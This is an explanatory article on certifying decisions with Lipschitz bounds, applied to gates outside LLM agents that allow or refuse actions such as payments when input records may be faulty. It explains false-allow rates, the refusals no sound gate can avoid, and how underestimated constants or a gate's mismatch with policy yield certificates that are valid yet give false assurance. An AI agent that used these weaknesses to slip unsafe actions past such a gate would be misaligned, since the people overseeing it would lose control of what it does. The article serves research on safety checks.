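# Certifying decisions under faulty inputs with Lipschitz bounds: the scaling factor, the allowed region and false allows

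## What does it mean to certify a decision against faulty input?

A robustness certificate is a proof that a particular decision would have been the same even if its input had been wrong by up to a stated amount. Interest in such proofs grew after machine learning researchers discovered that changes too small for a person to see could alter the answers of many trained image classifiers. Researchers repeatedly proposed defenses that withstood the attacks known at the time but failed against better ones. A certificate does not depend on which attacks anyone has tried. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount this history in their tutorial, *Lipschitz Thinking*, and add that the theory does not require the error to be intentional. The same mathematics therefore covers accidental input errors, such as a stale reading or a mislabeled field.

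### A gate, a record and a fault budget

Software agents built on large language models now take actions that nobody can undo. *Same Action, Different Justification*, a paper on how to authorize such agents, lists payments, code deployments and database updates among them. Before each payment, for example, an agent might fetch a record with a categorical field for its source (a credit check or a sanctions screen) and a numerical risk rating between 0 and 1. The agent then proposes to release the payment. A gate, a decision rule outside the agent, either allows the action or refuses it and passes it to a person for review.

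Suppose the company's policy, the true rule about which actions are safe, permits releasing a payment with a rating of up to 0.50 from a credit check but only up to 0.40 from a sanctions screen. A record arrives showing a rating of 0.37 from a credit check. If the record is correct, the payment is safe to release.

But the record may be wrong. A cache may have served an old rating, the rating may carry measurement noise, or the program that assembled the record may have attached one source's label to another source's number. The fault budget is the set of input errors that the certificate must withstand. In this example, it includes a numeric error of up to ε = 0.05 together with up to d = 1 wrong categorical field. Either error alone leaves this payment safe, since 0.42 is under the credit-check limit and 0.37 is under the sanctions limit. If both errors occur, the true rating is 0.42 from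 a sanctions screen, which is over the limit. The budget therefore has to be a set of combinations, because checking the two kinds of error separately would certify this payment as safe.

Most gates compute a number, the score, and allow the action when the score is positive. For the policy written out above, the score could be the limit minus the rating. A learned gate, typically a neural network trained on labeled examples, only approximates the policy, and its score has no such readable formula. The margin is how far the score lies above the point where the decision changes. For a gate with two outcomes, that point is zero, so the margin equals the score. For a classifier with several classes, the margin is the gap between the top two scores.

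What links the margin to the fault budget is the Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the score never changes by more than L times the distance the input moves. If L is 2, an error of 0.05 in the rating moves the score by at most 0.10. A score of 0.13 therefore stays positive whatever the error, and a score of 0.08 might not. (Distance means little for a field like "source", so there the gate has to try each alternative label in turn.)

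*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) defines a certificate as a yes-or-no function of the input. If the certificate returns yes, the classifier gives the same answer for every input within the chosen radius. A no is inconclusive, because the answer may be stable but the test too crude to prove it. The usual practice is to act on a yes and abstain on a no, which for the payment gate means refusing and sending the case to review.

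The gate doesn't have the true record, so it can only check records near the one it received. This works for numeric errors because they are symmetric. If the received rating is within 0.05 of the true one, the true one is within 0.05 of the received one, so a check around the received record includes it. For one-way faults, the gate must check the records that could have turned into the one it received. If a fault can turn the label "production" into "staging" but never the reverse, a gate that receives "staging" must also check "production", while a gate that receives "production" can rely on that label. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set to check the inverse ball, and give the example of text, where the set to check for insertions consists of deletions.

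A certificate guarantees that the gate's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. As Brau and colleagues point out, certifying a confidently wrong model guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighborhood. Suppose a learned gate places the sanctions limit at 0.48 when the policy sets it at 0.40. For a rating of 0.42, the gate's lowest score across the two sources is 0.06, enough to survive an error of 0.05 if L is 1. The certificate is valid, yet the gate has allowed a payment that is unsafe if the record came from a sanctions screen. Soundness therefore has to be defined relative to the policy. A sound gate never allows an input for which some error within the budget would make the action unsafe. A proof about the network establishes soundness only to the extent that the network's boundary follows the policy's boundary, a property called gate–policy fidelity.

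### Random faults and worst cases

Most faults in records are accidents, and a typical one is much milder than the worst error in the budget, so it is fair to ask why the guarantee should cover the worst. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare worst-case and probabilistic robustness in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*. Worst-case robustness scores an input 1 if the classifier's answer is correct under every perturbation in the budget, and 0 otherwise. Probabilistic robustness scores the input by the probability of a correct answer when the perturbation is drawn at random from some distribution. They prove that, averaged over inputs, the worst-case score is never larger than the probabilistic one for any distribution that stays inside the budget. This is because an input that withstands every perturbation scores 1 on both measures, while an input that fails the worst-case test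 scores 0 on that measure but may score higher on the other.

So a worst-case certificate also covers random noise, without anyone needing to know the noise's distribution. This is useful because, as Wang and colleagues point out, people seldom know the distribution and tend to assume it is Gaussian or uniform.

Noise can exceed the budget. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) handles this by separating the margin, which depends only on the geometry of the data, from the size of the error, which it treats as a random variable. Any bound on how often errors are large then becomes a bound on how often the result changes. If 97% of faults at the payment gate stay within the budget, at most 3% of all records can receive a certified allow when the gate would not have allowed the true record.

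A common objection to worst-case guarantees is that they are too conservative. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes this criticism of training against worst-case perturbations and proposes robustness to most perturbations as a middle course. The worst case overstates the danger of random noise much more when there are many inputs. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, showed that a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights tolerates random noise of about √k times the distance to its boundary, up to a constant factor, where k is the number of inputs. This is because a random error in many dimensions is nearly parallel to the boundary. For an image with 150,000 values, √k is close to 400, so the objection is strong. For a record with nine numeric fields, √k is 3, so a worst-case guarantee is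 only modestly conservative for gates over short records. Stale caches and swapped labels also don't produce the well-behaved noise that a probabilistic guarantee would need to be safe.

### Two ways for a gate to fail, and what to divide by

The robust-safe set is the set of inputs for which the action is safe under every error in the budget. In the payment example, these are the records with a rating of at most 0.35, whichever source they name, because the true source might be the sanctions screen and the true rating might be 0.05 higher. The allowed region is the set of inputs that the certified gate allows. By definition, a sound gate's allowed region lies inside the robust-safe set, however the gate is designed.

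An actual gate can err in two ways. It may refuse records that it could safely have allowed, which lowers the robust-safe allow rate, the share of the robust-safe set that the gate allows. It may also allow records outside the robust-safe set. The false-allow rate is the share of certified allows that are unsafe under the policy for some error within the budget.

That last phrase is easy to misread, because "unsafe among allowed" and "allowed among unsafe" sound alike but can differ greatly. Take 1,000 invented records, of which 400 are robust-safe and 600 are unsafe for at least one error in the budget. Gate A allows 200 of the robust-safe records and 6 of the unsafe ones. Gate B allows only 20 of the robust-safe records and the same 6 unsafe ones.

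| Quantity | Gate A | Gate B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust-safe allow rate: allowed robust-safe records ÷ all robust-safe records | 200/400 = 50% | 20/400 = 5% |
| False-allow rate: unsafe allows ÷ all allows | 6/206 = 2.9% | 6/26 = 23% |
| Allowed among unsafe: unsafe allows ÷ all unsafe records | 6/600 = 1% | 6/600 = 1% |
| Unsafe allows ÷ all records | 6/1,000 = 0.6% | 6/1,000 = 0.6% |

The second row matters to someone who has to trust the payments that went through without review, and gate B is far worse on it. The third row shows no difference between the two gates. The false-allow rate also depends on traffic. If the number of robust-safe records doubled, gate A's rate would fall by nearly half even though the gate had not changed.

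The fourth row also appears in the literature. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace a computationally demanding certificate with a stand-in that takes less computation, and they cap its false approvals. The cap applies to the share of all inputs that the stand-in approves even though a perturbation has flipped the classifier's answer. The event differs too, since a flipped answer need not be an unsafe one. In their main image experiment, they set the cap at 5%, and the stand-in approved about 56% of images. This kind of guarantee is valid, but the 5% is not the risk per approval, because at that approval rate the cap would still permit nearly 9% of approvals to be false.

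Neither of the first two rows means much without the other. A gate that refuses everything is sound, because it never allows anything unsafe, but it would be useless as a product, since every payment would wait for a person. *PACE* (2026), which treats a different danger, the leaking of secrets through an agent's tool calls, uses the soundness of such a gate in a proof. Its gates either intervene in a call, for instance by refusing it, or let it pass, and the gate that always intervenes guarantees that at least one sound gate exists. At the other extreme, a gate that allows all 1,000 records has a robust-safe allow rate of 100% and a false-allow rate of 60%.

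### Three kinds of test, and the study that compares them

How much of the robust-safe set a gate can recover depends partly on how it certifies decisions. Brau and colleagues sort the methods for neural networks into families. Formal verification uses a solver to determine exactly whether a decision holds within the budget, but the problem is NP-complete for common networks and the computation required grows with their size. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote. It works on any model, but it needs many evaluations and its guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound give a deterministic certificate from a single evaluation, provided that their margins after training are large enough.

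A July 2026 preprint on agents that act on records returned by software tools is the most direct study of the trade-off between allowing and refusing for gates like the one above. It uses three tests to certify that a proposed action stays authorized for every record within the fault budget. In most experiments, that budget is one wrong categorical field plus a numeric error of 0.10 after all numbers are put on a common scale. The exact test applies when the policy itself is available as code with linear numeric conditions, and evaluates each condition at its worst point. The Lipschitz test compares a learned gate's score with the certified constant times ε. The randomized-smoothing test takes the noisy vote, usually over 2,000 copies for each combination of categorical fields. Only the exact test certifies the policy. The other two certify a learned gate, so any mismatch between the gate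 and the policy carries over to their certificates. One team designed the gates, wrote most of the policies and ran the tests, so the results count as one source of evidence regardless of how many datasets they come from.

Its figures for a public set of card transactions show why the denominators matter. The exact test allows the whole robust-safe set, a robust-safe allow rate of 100%, but only about 57% of ordinary traffic. The remaining 43% goes to review because the policy forbids the action either for the input as reported or for some error within the budget.

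In another run, 6,032 of 10,000 records looked safe at face value but were not robust-safe. A learned gate with the Lipschitz test allowed only 1.5% of them, or about 90 records, yet its false-allow rate was 8.2%. The false-allow rate is higher because it is a share of the records the gate allowed, which numbered roughly 1,100 if those 90 were all of its unsafe allows. The preprint attributes these false allows to the network's poor fit to the policy, since every certificate was still valid for the network itself.

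## How does a Lipschitz bound turn a margin into a guarantee?

The proof behind the Lipschitz test is two lines long. Let x be the numeric fields of the record that the gate received, x′ any values that the true record might hold, and h the gate's score. Write ‖x′ − x‖ for the distance between them, which the fault budget limits to ε. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, the score at x′ lies below the score at x by at most L times that distance:

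h(x′) ≥ h(x) − L·‖x′ − x‖ ≥ h(x) − Lε.

If h(x) > Lε, the right-hand side is positive, so h(x′) is positive and the gate would have allowed the true record as well.

The gate computes h(x) in any case, so the certificate costs one extra comparison with a fixed number. The argument needs no fact about the network except L, and it covers every x′ within ε at once. (Finding an L that is provably large enough takes far more work than using it.)

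In *CAGE*, the preprint on tool records described above (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026), the gate tries every label that the budget permits for the categorical fields and requires the lowest resulting score to exceed Lε. L then has to bound only the effect of the numbers, however much a change of label moves the score.

### A limit of 0.60 and an error of 0.10

Suppose a policy permits an action for risk ratings up to 0.60, and the received rating may be off by up to 0.10. The simplest gate for this policy is h(x) = 0.60 − x. A change in the rating moves the score by the same amount, so L = 1 and the test becomes 0.60 − x > 0.10. The gate allows only received ratings below 0.50. A received rating of 0.46 has a score of 0.14 and passes, and the true rating is at most 0.56, which is within the policy's limit. A received rating of 0.53 is also under the limit, but its score of 0.07 is too small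 to pass, because the true rating might be 0.63.

Dividing the score by L gives the certified radius, the size of error up to which the proof holds for that record. At 0.46 the radius is 0.14, which is exactly the distance to the limit, so no method could certify more. But the radius can be smaller than the distance. Brau and colleagues explain that a score with L = 1 never exceeds the distance to the decision boundary, and is less than that distance if it changes more slowly than the maximum rate on the way there. Some researchers design networks called signed distance classifiers to keep the score and the distance equal.

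If the score is flatter than the proven bound allows, the guarantee covers only part of the true distance to the boundary. Suppose training had produced h(x) = 0.30 − 0.5x, which has the same boundary at 0.60, and the designer could prove only that L is at most 1. A rating of 0.46 would then score 0.07, and the gate would refuse it because it would allow only ratings below 0.40.

With several numeric fields, the policy might limit a weighted sum, w·x ≤ b, where w is the vector of weights. The score b − w·x has Lipschitz constant L = ‖w‖, the length of w, so the gate allows a record if b − w·x > ε‖w‖. Weights of 0.3 and 0.4 give a length of 0.5, so an error budget of ε = 0.10 lowers the effective limit by 0.05. Except when the two sides are equal, this is the same condition that the exact test of Delattre and colleagues checks when the policy is available as code.

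### Refusals that no method can avoid

The first gate above refuses ratings between 0.50 and 0.60 even though the policy permits them. Delattre and colleagues prove that every sound gate must do the same. Let m be the distance from the received record to the nearest record for which the action would be unsafe, under the worst labels that the budget permits. If m is less than ε, some record within the budget makes the action unsafe. A sound gate never allows such an input, so it can allow only inputs with m ≥ ε.

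This proof uses neither a score nor a Lipschitz constant, so it also applies to a solver, a vote over noisy copies, or a person who knows the policy perfectly but has only the faulty record. A reviewer can do better than the gate only by getting more information, such as a fresh record.

If the policy treats 0.60 as safe, no error within the budget reaches an unsafe value from exactly 0.50, so a sound gate may allow 0.50. The Lipschitz test still refuses it, because the test requires the score to be strictly larger than Lε. If 0.60 is unsafe, every sound gate must refuse 0.50. The distinction hardly matters in practice. Delattre and colleagues found 7 records exactly on this edge in 885,809 evaluations on their card-transaction data.

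The result also means that no sound gate can allow a larger share of traffic than the share with m ≥ ε. The exact test reaches that cap except for the few records on the edge, so the 57% of ordinary card traffic that it cleared is about the most that any sound gate could have cleared under the same policy and fault budget. On a public set of server-monitoring data, the figure was 46%. A better certificate can't raise the cap, so a company that wants to automate a larger share has to reduce the errors in its records or change its policy.

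So a low allow rate doesn't show that a certificate is weak until someone has counted the unavoidable refusals. For the flatter score above, the refusals between 0.50 and 0.60 come from the fault budget, and those between 0.40 and 0.50 come from the gate and its certificate. Delattre and colleagues split this second group further. They show that the Lipschitz test allows an input only if m exceeds ε plus two extra amounts:

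- The first is ε × (certified constant ÷ the steepest slope the score actually has, minus 1). In the example the constant is 1 and the slope is 0.5, so this adds 0.10 × (2 − 1) = 0.10.
- The second is the amount by which the gate underestimates the distance to the unsafe records. The example gate has its boundary in the right place, so this adds nothing.

The required distance is then 0.20, which matches the cutoff at 0.40.

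Formal verification and randomized smoothing cannot avoid refusals near the boundary either. A complete verifier either proves that the gate's decision holds throughout the budget or returns a counterexample, so it eliminates every refusal that a loose constant causes. However, the time that verification takes usually grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025). Smoothing's guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, and it covers the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, not the network's own answer. Massena and colleagues measured Lipschitz certificates as about 600 times as fast as smoothing for labeling the pixels of street scenes.

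### A stable decision can still be wrong

The two-line proof concerns h, not the policy, so a valid certificate could accompany an unsafe payment in the earlier example of the misplaced sanctions limit. Suppose a learned gate places the limit at 0.65 instead of 0.60, with h(x) = 0.65 − x and L = 1. The test now allows ratings below 0.55, and every rating it allows above 0.50, such as 0.53, is a false allow. A more precise L wouldn't remove any of these false allows, because 1 is already exact.

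Delattre and colleagues identify the missing condition, which is that the gate must never overestimate the distance m to the unsafe records. This means h(x)/L must be at most m for every input. If the gate then allows an input, h(x) > Lε, so m > ε and the action is safe throughout the budget. A gate that underestimates the distance refuses more than it has to but stays sound. In the example, the gate overestimates the distance by 0.05 everywhere, and the band of false allows is 0.05 wide.

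Nobody can check this condition at run time, because that requires knowing the policy. Researchers check it on labeled test data instead, but the usual measure from image classification doesn't suit this problem well. Brau and colleagues define certified robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at ε. Massena and colleagues similarly set the radius to zero for any input the model misclassifies. Both measures compare the model's answer with the correct answer for the original input.

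Using one label for the whole neighborhood is reasonable for images because, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) observed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, imperceptibly small changes to a picture don't normally change what it shows. But a policy limit can fall inside the neighborhood. The rating of 0.53 would count as a success on both measures, since the policy permits the action at 0.53 and the gate's answer is stable. It is still a false allow, because the policy forbids the action at 0.63. A test of gate–policy fidelity has to compare each certified allow with the policy over the whole fault budget.

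### More than two outcomes

A payment system may have to choose among three outcomes, such as releasing a payment, holding it for a day or freezing the account. Usually, the network computes a score for each outcome and the system picks the outcome with the highest score. The list of scores can have a Lipschitz constant, but the final choice can't, as Brau and colleagues note, because a tiny change in the input can switch it from one outcome to another.

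To state the certificate, measure the input error and the change in the scores with the same p-norm. For p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean distance, for p = 1 it is the sum of the absolute changes, and for p = ∞ it is the largest single change. The pick then stays the same for every error smaller than

radius = margin / (L · 2^(1/q)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The number q is the conjugate exponent of p. The factor 2^(1/q) appears because an error can lower the winning score and raise a rival's score at the same time. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, derive it as follows. The gap between the winner and a rival is the dot product of the scores with a vector that has +1 for the winner, −1 for the rival and 0 elsewhere. By Hölder's inequality, the gap changes by at most the q-norm of that vector times the p-norm of the change in the scores. The q-norm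 of the vector is (1 + 1)^(1/q) = 2^(1/q), and the p-norm of the change in the scores is at most Lε, so the gap shrinks by at most 2^(1/q)·Lε. Since the runner-up has the smallest gap, a margin larger than this amount protects the winner against every rival.

With the Euclidean norm, q is 2 and the factor is √2, about 1.41. An error within the budget can move the list of scores a distance of at most Lε. If all of that movement lowers the winner's score, the gap closes by Lε. If the movement is split equally, the winner's score falls and the rival's rises by Lε/√2 each, which closes the gap by √2·Lε, the most any split can achieve. When p is ∞, each score can move by the full Lε, so the factor is 2. When p is 1, the two movements share a total of Lε, so the factor is 1.

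For example, if the scores are 2.0 for release, 1.3 for hold and 0.2 for freeze, and L = 2 in the Euclidean norm, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/(2 × 1.41), or about 0.25. Bounding each score separately would require assuming that the top two could both move by the full Lε, which would reduce the certified radius to 0.175.

A gate with two outcomes needs the same factor if it scores "allow" and "refuse" separately. If L bounds the pair of scores, their difference can change at a rate of up to √2 L. A designer who subtracts one score from the other and keeps the old L would certify errors about 41% larger than the proof supports. The learned gate that Delattre and colleagues use has a single score, and L bounds that score directly, so the test h(x) > Lε is correct without the factor.

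### How the certificate developed

The Lipschitz constant was first used in this field to explain why networks fail. After finding that imperceptible changes could make every image network they tested misclassify images, Szegedy and colleagues bounded how much each layer can amplify a change in its input and multiplied the bounds. They pointed out that a small enough bound guarantees that no such failures exist, but a large one doesn't prove that a network is fragile. For AlexNet, an image classifier, the bounds they list for eight layers multiply to nearly 800,000, so dividing any realistic margin by the product gives a radius too small to be useful. They suggested penalizing large bounds during training but didn't turn a margin into a radius for a particular input.

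In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave what they describe as the first formal guarantee for individual inputs. Unlike the bound above, theirs uses the slope of the difference between two scores directly, so it needs no factor of √2. It also uses only the steepest slope within a distance R of the input, because a good classifier is nearly flat over large regions and steep only where the classes meet. A constant that holds everywhere is set by those steep regions, even for inputs far from them.

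A local slope measured within distance R of the input doesn't limit the slope farther away, so the certified radius can't exceed R. The certified radius is the smaller of R and the gap divided by the local slope, and the user picks the R that makes it largest. Suppose the gap is 0.30, and the slope is at most 1 within 0.25 of the input but rises to 3 farther away. With R = 0.25, the certified radius is the smaller of 0.25 and 0.30/1, which is 0.25. A constant valid everywhere would give only 0.30/3 = 0.10.

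In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local constants were up to 8 times smaller than the global ones. But each input requires computing a new local constant. Hein and Andriushchenko derived the bound for networks with one hidden layer and warned that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used a single Lipschitz constant, L, for the whole network and built the certificate into training. As Luo and colleagues describe the method, the designer chooses a radius c, and the training procedure adds √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class. With c = 0.10 and L = 2, it adds about 0.28. The correct class then scores highest only if its score was already more than 0.28 above every other, which is the margin the certificate requires at radius c. Training can achieve this by widening the gap between the scores or by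 lowering L.

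## Where does the Lipschitz constant come from, and what happens if it is too small?

The certificate and the training method above both take L as given. If L is too small, the proof fails, whereas an L that is larger than necessary only adds refusals. Suppose a score can change at a rate of 2, but the designer assumes L = 1. With ε = 0.10, the gate allows a record with a score of 0.15, even though an error within the budget could lower that score to −0.05. In general, if L is too small by a factor of r, the guarantee holds only for errors up to ε/r, and the problem cannot be detected from the gate's output.

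A designer can fix the constant before training, compute an upper bound from the trained weights, or estimate the constant from samples. Estimating is the easiest of the three, but it is the only one that doesn't prove a bound on the constant.

### Networks built to have a constant of 1

A simple neural network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights and add fixed numbers, with nonlinear functions such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If one layer can stretch a change in its input by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together can stretch it by at most 6. So if no layer stretches a change, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whatever values the weights take during training. ReLU never stretches a change, so only the weight matrices need to be controlled.

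The spectral norm of a matrix W is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it equals W's largest singular value. Orthogonal matrices, those with WᵀW = I, have a spectral norm of 1. Luo and colleagues show this by writing the squared length of Wv as vᵀWᵀWv = vᵀv, which is the squared length of v. An orthogonal layer therefore rotates or reflects a change in its input without altering the size of that change.

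Ordinary training would soon push a weight matrix away from orthogonality. The Cayley transform avoids this by letting training adjust a free matrix θ and computing the layer's weights from it:

1. Take any square matrix θ, for example one with rows (1, 0.7) and (0.2, 3).
2. Subtract its transpose to get A = θ − θᵀ, which here has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). Transposing A only flips its sign.
3. Compute W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, which here has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

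W is orthogonal for every θ, so it preserves length. In the example, an input error of (0.03, 0.04) has length 0.05, and W turns it into (−0.014, 0.048), which also has length 0.05. Gradient descent trains θ like any other weights, and after training the designer computes W once and stores it. For a gate, a final row of weights of length 1 turns the last layer's output into a single score.

The transform can't produce every orthogonal matrix (a half-turn, for example), but designers have several alternatives. Björck's method starts from a matrix whose singular values are all at most 1 and repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.50 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Stopping early leaves the values slightly below 1, so the bound of 1 still holds. Adding a penalty on deviations from orthogonality to the training objective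 is less reliable. Brau and colleagues explain that it leaves the weights only close to orthogonal, so the designer has to compute the constant afterwards instead of assuming it is 1.

A gate can still be accurate when its constant is limited in this way. The ideal score is the distance to the policy's boundary, and a distance never changes faster than the input moves, so its constant is 1. Whether a network can approximate that score depends on its architecture. A plain stack of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent even the absolute value |x| at its full slope, and a policy that forbids values too far from a target in either direction needs that function. But Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that networks with suitable layers and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can approximate any single-output function with a constant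 of 1 on a bounded region. The proof does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

Brau and colleagues show the benefit by comparing two networks on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. An ordinary network's margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, even though it started at 10.2, which looks very safe. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

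Such radii are still small. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, measured them for SortNet, an image classifier with a built-in Lipschitz constant of 1. On CIFAR-10, 78% of unaltered images had a certified radius of at least 0.1 in Euclidean distance. The share was 41% at a radius of 0.3, 14% at 0.5 and zero at 1.0. These shares include stable answers that are wrong, so certified accuracy can't be higher than these figures. Brau and colleagues report that doubling the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

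Some architectures have no finite Lipschitz constant. Standard attention, the central mechanism in large language models, computes weights from its input and then applies them to the same input, so its output behaves somewhat like x², whose slope grows without limit as x grows. Researchers have designed replacements with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built on attention) certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. A small gate over a few numeric fields can avoid this problem by not using attention, but a language model acting as its own gate cannot.

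### Upper bounds computed after training

For an existing network, the simplest bound is the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. This bound is always valid but often far too large. For example, a gate might take two inputs, an amount a and a risk rating r. Its first layer outputs 2a and 0.5r, which ReLU leaves unchanged because neither is negative. The second layer ignores the first number, doubles the second and subtracts the result from 0.60. The score is therefore 0.60 − r, so this is the same gate as in the earlier example, with a true constant of 1.

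Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. With ε = 0.10, the gate must require a score above 0.40 instead of 0.10, and it allows only ratings below 0.20 instead of 0.50. Multiplying the norms assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Here the first layer stretches the amount, but the second layer discards it. In a deep network, this pessimistic assumption is repeated at every layer, which helps explain the bound of nearly 800,000 for AlexNet. Orthogonal layers avoid this problem because they stretch every direction equally.

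Designers can also loosen the bound by assigning overly large constants to the nonlinear functions. Luo and colleagues found published work that gave the sigmoid, an S-shaped function, a constant of 1. They prove that the exact value is ¼. Using 1 is safe, but each sigmoid layer then makes the product four times larger than necessary. Residual connections can loosen the bound further, because the constant of a sum is at most the sum of the constants. A block that adds its input to the output of a layer with a constant of 1 gets a bound of 2, so ten such blocks in a row get a bound of 1,024.

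A semidefinite bound is tighter because it considers neighboring layers together. In the example, let Δr be a change in the rating and Δv the resulting change in the output of the ReLU that carries it. The input to that ReLU changes by 0.5Δr. Since ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change, Δv lies between 0 and 0.5Δr, which means that Δv(0.5Δr − Δv) is never negative. Ordinary algebra then gives

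(Δr)² − (2Δv)² = (Δr − 2Δv)² + 8Δv(0.5Δr − Δv).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so 2|Δv|, the change in the score, is at most |Δr|. This proves that L = 1, the exact value, whereas the product gave 4. For a larger network, a solver uses a semidefinite program to find multipliers like the 8 in this equation, one for each ReLU, that make the proven constant as small as possible. The computation required rises steeply with the number of neurons, which matters much less for a gate over nine fields than for an image classifier.

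Local bounds reduce the constant by covering only a small region of inputs. Some ReLUs output zero everywhere in that region, so the calculation can leave out their weights. Like the local slopes of Hein and Andriushchenko, these bounds hold only inside the region.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a careful regional bound in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*. They certify a robot's planned movements, and their constant limits how quickly a simulator's error can change from one situation to another. For one simulated vehicle they had a formula for that error, so they could bound its slope at all speeds up to 5.4. They divided this range into 20,000 cells, bounded the slope in each cell using 80-digit arithmetic, and rounded the result up. The largest bound was 0.061460.

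The corresponding constant in their experiments was 0.092187, which they obtained by multiplying a base value by 1.5, so the base value was 0.061458, very slightly below the certified one. The base value might still have been large enough, since the certified figure is an upper bound, but the calculation would not have proved it.

### Estimates approach the constant from below

To estimate L, a designer can sample many pairs of inputs, divide the change in the score by the distance for each pair, and keep the largest ratio. For a smooth score, L equals the maximum length of its gradient, so a designer can also search for the input where the gradient is longest. Both methods find slopes that actually occur, so their estimates can't exceed L, but they can be too small if the score is steeper somewhere that wasn't checked.

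An estimate can therefore disprove a proposed bound. Luo and colleagues used a gradient search in this way to check the constants they had derived for common nonlinear functions. When a designer has both a proven bound and an estimate, the true constant lies between them, and the gap shows how much a better proof could lower the bound.

A network that appears to have a fixed Lipschitz constant by design can also depend on an estimate. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm so that the result has norm 1. The norm is usually computed with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a trial vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction that the matrix stretches most. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method approaches the norm from below, so stopping it early gives a value that is too small.

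Consider a layer that stretches one direction by 1.0 and the perpendicular direction by 0.9. If the trial vector starts at (0.1, 1), mostly along the weaker direction, the estimate of the layer's norm after ten rounds is 0.94. Dividing the layer by 0.94 gives it a true norm of 1.06. If ten layers have the same error, the network's Lipschitz constant may be as large as 1.8, although its designer treats it as 1.

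Gram iteration approaches the norm from above instead. It starts with the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which is never less than the spectral norm. It then multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, computes the same quantity for the new matrix, and takes its square root. It repeats this with each new matrix, taking the fourth root the second time, the eighth root the third time, and so on. For the same layer, the successive bounds are 1.35, 1.13, 1.05 and 1.01. Stopping early reduces the number of allowed records but doesn't invalidate the certificate.

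### A false certificate from a constant that passed its test

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when the supplied constant is too small. Their method, ForeReach, checks a fixed sequence of robot controls before the robot executes it. It uses a simulator, a small set of single-step observations of the real system, and a declared Lipschitz constant for the simulator's error. From these, it computes a tube, a region for each time step that should contain the robot's real position. ForeReach certifies the sequence only if the whole tube avoids the obstacle.

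Before computing the tube, ForeReach checks the declared constant against the data. If the errors at two observed points differ by more than the constant times the distance between the points, plus an allowance for measurement noise, the constant or the noise limit must be wrong, and ForeReach does not certify anything.

For the experiment, the researchers used a simulator error that was flat at every observed point and rose steeply above a certain speed. The steepest slope measured in the tested region was 31.7 times the declared constant. Measurement can only underestimate the steepest slope, so the constant was too small by at least that factor. No pair of observations contradicted the constant, so the check passed. ForeReach certified the plan, but the tube was too narrow to contain the real path, which ran into the obstacle.

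When the researchers added measurement noise, the check passed again, but ForeReach refused the plan at step 7. The noise had widened the tube until it touched the obstacle, so the refusal was correct only by luck. They then halved the declared constant, which was already too small. The check now caught the error, but in only 9 of 140 conditions.

More sophisticated estimation would not have helped. The researchers ran three published slope estimators on the same observations, and each returned 0.000 because every sampled slope was flat. They also prove that this weakness is unavoidable, because any finite set of observations leaves gaps. A function can have an arbitrarily steep bump inside a gap and still match every observation, so data can refute a declared constant but never confirm it.

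More data from familiar situations may make matters worse. In another experiment, a comparison method fitted a single error limit to all observations of a simulated car. On plans that left the observed region, its tubes contained 42% of the real paths with 25 observations, but under 5% with 400. The new observations all came from the same corridor, so they narrowed the tube without adding information about where the car was going. Sampling slopes from a payment gate's ordinary traffic carries a similar risk, because most records may lie far from the steep part of the score.

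The designer of a learned gate, however, is better placed than Huang and colleagues, whose constant describes a physical system with unknown behavior between observations. The designer has all the gate's weights and can use them to compute a proven bound, though it may be loose. There is therefore little reason to rely on sampling for a small network.

### How often is an estimate large enough?

Proven bounds are usually too loose to use for large pretrained image classifiers, and Zhang and colleagues measured how well an estimate performs instead. Their detector uses the multi-class certificate to filter images. If an attacker changes the classifier's answer by moving an image by at most ε, the altered image has a margin of at most √2·Lε. Refusing every image with a margin up to that value catches every such attack if L is large enough.

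The detector estimates L separately for each image. It searches for a nearby point with a lower margin, taking ten small steps, and calculates the slope between the two points. To judge the estimate, the researchers compare it with the smallest constant that satisfies the inequality for that particular attack:

L* = (margin of the original + margin of the altered image) / (√2 × distance between them).

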